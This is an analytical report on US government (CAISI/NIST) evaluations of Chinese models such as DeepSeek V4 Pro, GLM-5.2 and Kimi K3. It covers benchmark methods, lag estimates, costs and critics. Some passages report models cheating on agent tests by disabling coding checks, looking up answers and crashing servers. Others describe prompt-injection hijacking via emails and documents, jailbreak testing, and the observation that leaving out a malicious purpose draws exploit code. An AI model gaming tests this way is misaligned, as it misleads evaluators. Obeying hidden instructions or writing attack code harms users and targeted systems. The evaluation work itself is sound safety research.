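| DeepSeek performed "slightly worse on certain benchmarks" | True for general knowledge, but far too mild for hacking |
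| CAISI should have tested early American models such as GPT-3 | It did not, but few buyers in 2025 would have been choosing between V3.1 and GPT-3 |
| The White House ordered the evaluation | True, and NIST said so in the announcement |

Hartford accepts the central security result, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. He attributes it to lower spending on safety training and advises developers to test any model and add their own filters. CAISI gave developers similar advice, but they disagree about whether such a vulnerability justifies talk of national security. Hartford weakens his argument by accusing NIST of lying without identifying a false measurement in the report.

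### Whether the numbers are right

Lambert and Brand made a more technical criticism. They found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But they thought CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified score was much too low because the agent software used in the test was weak, and that the report therefore "undersells" DeepSeek in software engineering.

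They are probably right that V3.1 could have solved more than 54.8 percent of the tasks with better software, but this might not have narrowed the gap. CAISI's software may also have held back GPT-5 and Opus 4, so a fairer set-up could have raised all the scores by similar amounts. A tester would have to run each model in the software that suits it best to settle the question. Brand and Lambert (2026) repeated the objection in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, though they disagreed with each other about how far open models really trailed closed ones.

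CAISI also found cheating when it searched the logs of its past agent tests in November 2025. It defined cheating as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Some models had looked up answers to hacking challenges online. Others had switched off the checks in a coding task or crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find. CAISI counted successful cheating in at least 0.3 percent of the logs for Cybench, about 0.3 percent for SWE-Bench Verified, and 4.8 percent for CVE-Bench.

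The first two rates are too low to matter much. The CVE-Bench rate could matter if a few models did most of the cheating. If the logs came equally from the seven models in the DeepSeek evaluation, and only GPT-5 and Opus 4 cheated, each would have gained about 17 points. Without cheating, their lead over V3.1 would fall from about 30 points to 12 or 13, which is roughly two of the 15 tasks. This is only an illustration, because CAISI's logs may have covered other models and its rates are minimums. The possibility is another reason to rely on Cybench for the claim that DeepSeek was behind in hacking.

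Research from outside the government supports the security findings. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation for the research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every domain they tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Because V4 Pro is a later model, the result does not confirm CAISI's exact figure of 94 percent for R1-0528, but it makes it unlikely that CAISI got such a high figure simply by setting up the model badly or choosing an unusual jailbreak.

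### The case for the evaluation

Defenders of the evaluation focused more on its conclusions than its methods. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models and compared the models' spread to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

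Both went further than CAISI's evidence. The US government worried about Huawei largely because a company supplying telecoms equipment might keep some access to the networks it had helped build. DeepSeek has no such access to a model that someone has downloaded, though a backdoor in the weights would be partly similar. The case for banning DeepSeek's app from government phones depends mainly on what happens to users' data, which CAISI did not test. Hartford accused NIST of confusing the app with the weights, but that criticism applies more to LaHood's use of the report.

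People who wanted a tough policy on China drew different conclusions from CAISI's results. Lutnick presented them as proof of American dominance. In FDD's policy brief, Burnham accepted the findings but was less confident, writing that the United States appeared to be winning "for now". He saw DeepSeek's rapid improvement as a reason for tighter export controls.

In June 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, supporters used the DeepSeek work to defend the office. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek with American models and its research on security vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable argument for having a government testing office, but it does not address the complaint about framing, because an office can do useful tests and still present the results in a one-sided way.

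The best argument for the evaluation is that buyers needed it. According to Axios, no government agency had previously published a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models. A small company choosing a model for an email agent would probably lack the staff to run thousands of hijacking trials. Its risk of being hijacked would be the same whether CAISI meant to protect customers or help OpenAI, and the company could use the results without sharing Lutnick's opinion of foreign AI.

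Defenders can also say that CAISI was following a lawful instruction in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST has long had the job of promoting American industrial competitiveness as well as measurement science. It stated the order openly in the announcement, which makes it hard to accept Hartford's view that the agency disguised its purpose. Lutnick is a political appointee whose department promotes American business, so it is unsurprising that he promoted it too.

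A lawful instruction can still produce a biased choice of tests. CAISI measured several things on which DeepSeek was likely to do badly, including repetition of Chinese government narratives. It did not measure the main advantages of open weights, such as the ability to keep data in-house or study the model's internal workings. CAISI's orders explain this selection, but they also mean the evaluation cannot support a general conclusion about which country's AI is the better choice.

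A tester can reduce this problem by choosing the questions before choosing the target. *Hawkish AI*, from the think tank CSIS, added DeepSeek to an existing benchmark for foreign-policy bias in language models. Because the benchmark came first, CSIS is unlikely to have picked the questions to expose DeepSeek's particular faults.

### Chinese reactions

DeepSeek does not seem to have replied publicly to the evaluation. The clearest statements from Chinese officials came a year later, about a different American document. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distilling here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew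 about the activity.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Hartford had made much the same charge about the DeepSeek evaluation, though he blamed American companies as well as the government.

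These statements show how Beijing interprets American criticism of its AI companies, but they are not evidence for or against CAISI's results. Whether DeepSeek copied American models is a separate question from whether its models resist jailbreaks. DeepSeek was well placed to challenge the security findings because it had the same weights as CAISI and could have run public jailbreaks on them and published the results.

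## May 2026: DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month lag

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on April 24, 2026. The larger one, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. CAISI published its evaluation on May 1. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

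To get the eight-month figure, CAISI combined many test results into one ability score and converted that score into a length of time. The test results look mostly sound, but the conversion depends on choices that could change the answer by two or three months. A lag of five or six months would also fit much of the published evidence.

### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI had described five of the nine benchmarks in its first DeepSeek report: SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA (this time in its expert-checked "Diamond" version), OTIS-AIME, SMT and PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. NIST described the other four alongside the V4 Pro results:

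- **CTF-Archive-Diamond** has 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.
- **PortBench** gives an agent a working command-line program and asks it to rewrite the program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.
- **FrontierScience**, from OpenAI, has expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology.
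- **ARC-AGI-2** has abstract puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples.

NIST describes PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 in CAISI's evaluation as held-out. CAISI built PortBench and has not published its tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are only "semi-private", meaning a limited number of outsiders may have seen them.

CAISI committed to this suite in advance, which prevented it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and the model's maximum reasoning effort. To check its set-up, CAISI compared its GPQA-Diamond result with DeepSeek's, and both were about 90 percent. A serious error in loading or running the weights is therefore unlikely. However, GPQA requires no tools, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether CAISI's agent software suited the model.

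The table gives the percentage scores. The last row gives CAISI's estimate of each model's overall ability, with a 95 percent margin of error.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly imputed) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
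| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Estimated ability | All | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but scored far below it on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges.

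### From passes and failures to an ability score

CAISI based its ability scores on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method for comparing students who have sat exams of different difficulty. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

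p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates both abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. For V4 Pro, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The additional benchmarks were probably mostly older ones that connect V4 Pro with models from 2025. A model can be missing results on some benchmarks, as long as enough other models have results on both those benchmarks and the ones it completed.

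CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

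GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. That makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time.

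The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a benchmark score. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 2 percent chance in the other half, for an average of 46 percent. Multiplying the odds by 14 raises the chances to 99 percent and 22 percent, but the average only to 61 percent. Two models can therefore be 460 points apart and still have fairly similar scores on a test with many very easy or very hard tasks.

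### How a score becomes a date

The lag measures how long ago American models reached V4 Pro's level of ability, which may differ from the time Chinese developers will need to match GPT-5.5. NIST names GPT-5 as the American model that performs most like V4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out.

NIST also charted ability against release date, with a trend line for each country. In its July report, CAISI explained that it fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those with higher estimated ability than any earlier model from that country. The lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in months.

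If GPT-5 is at about 800 points, the American frontier rose by roughly 200 points in the six months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 33 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score would move the lag by less than a month. But this margin covers only the uncertainty of the fit, and a different selection of benchmarks could change the score by much more.

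The choice of date also matters, because the frontier moves in steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes its own ability index, which is also based on IRT. On that index, GPT-5 scores 150.0, GPT-5.1 (released November 13, 2025) scores 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (released five days later) scores 153.5. If the American frontier stayed near GPT-5's level until mid-November, V4 Pro's lag could reasonably be given as eight and a half months, counting from GPT-5's release, or about five months, counting from when American models moved past GPT-5.

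A trend line smooths out the steps, which avoids choosing between these dates but can hide a real jump by one developer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026), compared the methods on Epoch's scale for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Comparison with the nearest American models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and fitted trend lines gave 6.1 months.

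### Three benchmarks account for most of the gap

In the form of IRT that CAISI used, models tested on the same tasks rank in order of their weighted average scores, so the nine published scores can show roughly where the gap comes from. With each domain weighted equally, GPT-5.5 averages 83 percent and V4 Pro 63 percent. CTF-Archive-Diamond contributes 7.8 points of the 20-point difference, ARC-AGI-2 6.6 and PortBench 3.4, which together make up almost nine tenths of it. The mathematics tests combined contribute less than half a point. These figures are approximate because CAISI's calculation also included benchmarks that are not in the table.

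Mathematics contributes so little because the tests had become too easy. All four models scored at least 90 percent on all three, which left little room for a better model to score higher. The domains therefore had unequal influence despite their equal weights. Harder problems might have shown a larger gap, or they might have shown that V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5.

The score that contributes most is also the least certain. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used IRT to predict its performance on the rest from its estimated ability. This assumes that challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro, so the result would be wrong if V4 Pro had unusual strengths or weaknesses on the challenges CAISI left out. NIST did not say how large the subset was or why CAISI used one, though the short time between release and publication may have been the reason.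 In July, CAISI published a margin of error for each of V4 Pro's other scores but not for this one.

British results suggest that V4 Pro's hacking ability was at least somewhat better than GPT-5's. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused the short tasks, and the testers retried when it did. If CAISI counted refusals as failures, its score for V4 Pro would be slightly too low.

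V4 Pro averages 79 percent across the three domains other than cyber and abstract reasoning, compared with 82 percent for Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. A company that wants help with science, mathematics and ordinary programming could reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was much less than eight months behind. A government worried about hacking would care more about the cyber results, which this average excludes.

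### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

NIST contrasted its finding with DeepSeek's data, which showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were then about two months old. Many of the scores DeepSeek published fit that description. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, the company reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6.

But DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* rates the model slightly below closed frontier models as an agent and describes its reasoning as slightly weaker than that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimates that the model's development trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted this concession and found it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. NIST left the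 concession out, which made the disagreement look larger than it was.

The remaining difference could come from contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or close copies of them in training, so its score partly reflects memory. A developer can also train a model heavily on the kinds of tasks in a popular benchmark without copying any answers. Both would raise V4 Pro's scores on public tests more than on held-out ones.

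The two software benchmarks seem to fit this explanation. V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which is not. However, GPT-5.4 mini's score falls by 32 points between the two benchmarks, close to V4 Pro's 30-point drop. OpenAI may have trained its small model on SWE-Bench-like problems too, or PortBench may simply be much harder for any model below the frontier. The hacking result is even harder to explain by contamination, because V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that benchmark is public.

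Data on many models provide better evidence for contamination, or for training towards the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, close to CAISI's estimate, and 4 to 6 months on public ones, close to DeepSeek's.

The post also describes two problems that could exaggerate the lag on private tests. Testers often use outside hosts for open models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself. Closed models may have had an advantage on ARC-AGI-2, because official testing sends the benchmark's tasks to the servers of those models' developers. CAISI's use of the semi-private tasks does not remove that advantage.

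The choice of benchmarks explains at least part of the difference, even if there was no cheating or memorisation. DeepSeek's main comparison has 22 benchmarks, including tests of factual recall, competitive programming, web search and very long documents, but it leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and has no hacking test. V4 Pro was weak on both in CAISI's suite. Neither selection is obviously the right way to measure overall ability.

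NIST's chart of the disagreement makes CAISI's case look stronger than the full suite does. According to the caption, one half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI had fixed the suite in advance, but it chose the benchmarks for this half of the chart based on the results. Including FrontierScience and PUMaC, on which V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6, would have made the contrast less striking.

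Self-reported scores are usually higher than independent ones. SPAR (2026) found an average gap of 5 percentage points across 194 pairs of scores, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. DeepSeek's self-reported score on SWE-Bench Verified was 7 points above CAISI's, so it was not unusually inflated.

### How much the lag depends on CAISI's method

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the published scores than NIST's page suggests. CAISI's results from December 2025 include GPT-5's scores on four of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro beat all four:

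| Benchmark | GPT-5 (published December 2025) | V4 Pro (published May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

The last three leads are small, and CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. But V4 Pro probably led on ARC-AGI-2 as well. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of its authors agreed that an official score of 40 percent would put V4 Pro level with American models from November 2025, which are about five months older. CAISI measured 46 percent for V4 Pro. Its scores also seem to run lower than the official ones, since it measured 63 percent for Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5, against official scores of about 69 and 85.

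If CAISI was right to rate the two models level, GPT-5 must have done better elsewhere, most likely on cyber tasks, since it was the strongest model on Cybench in 2025. Readers cannot check this because NIST's table for V4 Pro has no column for GPT-5. The omission is important because the eight-month lag is measured from GPT-5's release.

CAISI's version of IRT gives each model a single ability for all domains. This implies that a model that is better at mathematics will be better at hacking too. V4 Pro does not fit that pattern well, so its overall score depends on the mix of tests. If CAISI had given less weight to abstract reasoning, or more to harder mathematics, V4 Pro's lag could have been noticeably different. Epoch's index also uses one ability for everything, but it accounts for the fact that some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. CAISI chose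 the simpler form because it was easy to use and predicted results well.

A smaller technical issue is that the formula is for tasks that a model either solves or fails, while PortBench gives partial credit. NIST excluded PortBench from its cost comparison for this reason but did not explain how CAISI had included it in the ability score.

CAISI ran every model with the same ReAct agent, which may have lowered V4 Pro's scores on the coding and hacking tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 7 points lower than in DeepSeek's tests, while Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower than the figure DeepSeek listed for it. This suggests that CAISI's set-up suited V4 Pro less well, although DeepSeek also had a strong incentive to find the best set-up for its own model.

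DeepSeek's limits were also looser than CAISI's. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context, while CAISI stopped each SWE-Bench attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens. An agent that took all 500 steps and read an average of 100,000 tokens at each would use a million weighted tokens on repeated reading alone, twice CAISI's limit. Most attempts presumably end long before that, so CAISI's limit would matter mainly on the hardest tasks.

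A higher token limit would not necessarily have narrowed the gap, because American models could also have used the extra tokens. When UK AISI raised its limit for short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This suggests that the limit did not distort the cyber comparison, but it does not show whether the same is true for PortBench.

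The trend lines are least reliable for predicting whether the lag will grow. If the American line rises by 50 points a month, the Chinese line rises by 40, and the current gap is 400 points, the lag is eight months now and will be more than ten in a year. But since only a few models count as frontier models, a single strong Chinese model could steepen the Chinese line enough to reverse that forecast.

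### Critics and other estimates

Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as evidence of a widening gap, and so did The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But The Decoder objected that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", though it did not identify an error in CAISI's calculation.

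The Artificial Analysis index does not clearly refute the eight-month lag. Its scores cannot exceed 100, which can make differences between the best models look smaller. scaling01 says the index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming problems, and considers it a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. SPAR found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold with the choice of metric, so it is normal for two indexes to disagree.

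Other researchers have also found a growing gap. The LessWrong post found that open models were closest to closed ones around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had fallen further behind since. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Both compare open models with closed ones rather than one country's models with another's, but the two kinds of comparison overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights.

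Epoch's four-month estimate is half of CAISI's eight, but it uses a generous criterion that treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the true gap because it relies on public benchmarks. In an Epoch AI comparison of the United States and China from before V4 Pro's release, the American lead had ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

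CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore towards the high end of the general estimates, but well within their range. Later estimates for cyber ability alone were mostly between four and seven months, including six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that October.

### V4 Pro was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its September 2025 finding on cost. The differences ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. NIST included this in its key findings and called V4 Pro "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability". It would probably have given the result less prominence if it had been determined to make DeepSeek look bad.

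CAISI counted the cost of tasks that both models solved, as it had in 2025. It left out PortBench because that benchmark awards partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. GPT-5.4 mini was a reasonable match for V4 Pro, with an estimated ability of 749 against V4 Pro's 800. Given the margins of error, the two may have been equally capable.

These were the developers' prices per million tokens:

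| Type of token | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but only a fifth as much for repeated input. This favours agents, whose input is mostly repeated. An agent that reads 100,000 new tokens and 2.9 million repeated ones and writes 50,000 would cost 39 cents with V4 Pro and 52 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A customer whose host gives no discount for repeated input would lose this advantage and pay far more. On exam questions, output makes up most of the bill, and V4 Pro's output was 23 percent cheaper per token, so it would cost more only if it wrote at least 30 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

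The saving is much larger compared with a big closed model. UK AISI estimated that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. The two models had performed about equally well overall. CAISI's result could not show a difference this large because its rules excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro.

DeepSeek also seems to have cut its prices again after May. UK AISI reported that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro. At the prices CAISI used, the same number of tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them had been repeated input.

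## July to September 2026: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI published its next three evaluations of Chinese models between July 17 and September 17, 2026, and hacking was central to all of them. The subject had become more urgent in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Filters and limits on access would offer no protection if a Chinese developer published the weights of a model with similar abilities.

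The Chinese models improved quickly over the summer. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored between 21 and 24 percent in CAISI's July publications. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored between 52 and 61 percent that autumn, depending on who ran the test and how they counted repeated attempts. Testers in Britain, Japan and the United States broadly agreed that the models had become more capable and that their safeguards did little to restrain them. The testers disagreed more about how far the Chinese models were behind American ones.

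### GLM-5.2's abilities

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with public weights on June 16. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the US models by about six months overall and four months in cyber ability.

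The table gives the scores as percentages. It leaves out three mathematics tests on which all five models scored at least 95 percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (partly imputed) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
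| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro. The two scored within about two points of each other on all seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, and differences that small could easily be chance. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model released four months later.

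Part of the explanation is probably that CAISI had changed its tests. The July calculation used 15 benchmarks. It added ExploitBench and left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro, the leading Chinese model, had scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 in May. Removing that test would tend to make Chinese models look closer to the frontier, so the drop in the overall lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up.

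Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed the comparison with Anthropic's models. GLM-5.2 scored about 18 points lower than the older Opus 4.6 had in May on the held-out PortBench, but only about four points lower on the public SWE-Bench Verified. As with V4 Pro, the larger gap on PortBench is only weak evidence that the developer had trained towards the public test.

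### What an ExploitBench score means

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Each concerns a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to work out how an attacker could use the flaw, but it does not have to discover it, because it gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw.

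A full attack has several stages. The model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program. It then tries to read and change memory that should be off limits, and to control which instruction the program runs next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. The benchmark divides these stages into 16 flags per task, and a model's score is the percentage of all flags it captures.

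GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 percent means that it captured about 3.4 of 16 flags on average. A model can do that without completing a single attack, so the score is not the share of flaws for which it wrote working attacks. A higher score can also be a poor measure of how close a model is to being dangerous, because an attacker gains far more from the last few flags than from the first few. For someone defending a browser, the number of tasks that end in code execution is more useful than the average.

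CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and gave each model up to 300 messages per task. It also turned on AutoNudge, which presumably prompts a model to continue if it stops early. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

The results on security and safeguards were mixed, and some clearly favoured GLM-5.2. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on each model in a simulated workspace. The attacks hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and the attacker had four goals. For each combination of goal and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on one set of examples and tested it on another. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

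This was a better test than the one NIST described in September 2025, because CAISI chose the strongest attack for each model separately. CAISI also ran a program that wrote new attacks and kept improving them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American models. That result is weaker, since it covers only one goal and one hiding place, with five runs per model. But it matters more for anyone facing a determined attacker, who would not use only public attacks.

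To test resistance to jailbreaking, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. These results can't be compared directly with the 94 percent compliance rate for DeepSeek's R1-0528, because CAISI used different requests, but they show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist public jailbreaks.

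GLM-5.2 did not refuse to write exploits, however, when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. The difference probably comes from wording, since the 30 requests included a malicious purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks were just requests for an exploit. An attacker who knows this can leave out the purpose and does not need a jailbreak.

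Z.ai could reasonably reply that security researchers also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders. American companies try to handle this by giving trusted defenders more access, but Z.ai cannot control access this way once users have downloaded the weights.

The biology results were less favourable. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models, which had their developers' filters on. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how much they would help someone trying to make a weapon. As with DeepSeek's models, none of these results covers copies that have been modified to stop refusing requests.

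### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were due to be released. NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at the early and middle stages of an attack, but it did not achieve code execution, the final stage, on any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

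The institutes also used The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. The simulation tests whether a model can keep to a plan, move between machines and recover from mistakes, whereas ExploitBench tests deep work on one flaw at a time.

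On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine reached only about step 15 on average. Two closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to establish how often Kimi K3 would succeed. Even if it succeeded one time in four on average, it would have about a 25% chance of completing the attack no more than once in ten attempts. The single success does show that the model can complete a long attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. A real company might be harder to attack, because the simulation has no security staff trying to stop the intruder, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its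 designers put there on purpose.

NIST described Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, which is accurate for both tests. It also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability for its chart of capability over time, but it based this estimate only on ExploitBench results, while the other models' estimates covered more kinds of hacking. NIST acknowledged that this made the margin of error larger. If a model were unusually strong or weak on browser flaws, its position on the chart would also be off by more than that margin.

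### How the institutes reached Kimi K3

NIST did not explain how Kimi K3 was accessed and did not mention any help from Moonshot. Earlier in July, UK AISI had written that it planned to test the model once the weights were public, as it had done with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. This suggests that UK AISI did not yet have the weights.

The institutes most likely used a hosted version that was also available to ordinary customers, since Moonshot had already launched the model. That would also fit NIST's remark that the "hosting setup" had limited them to a few tests. Moonshot may have given them private access, but no published evidence suggests that it did.

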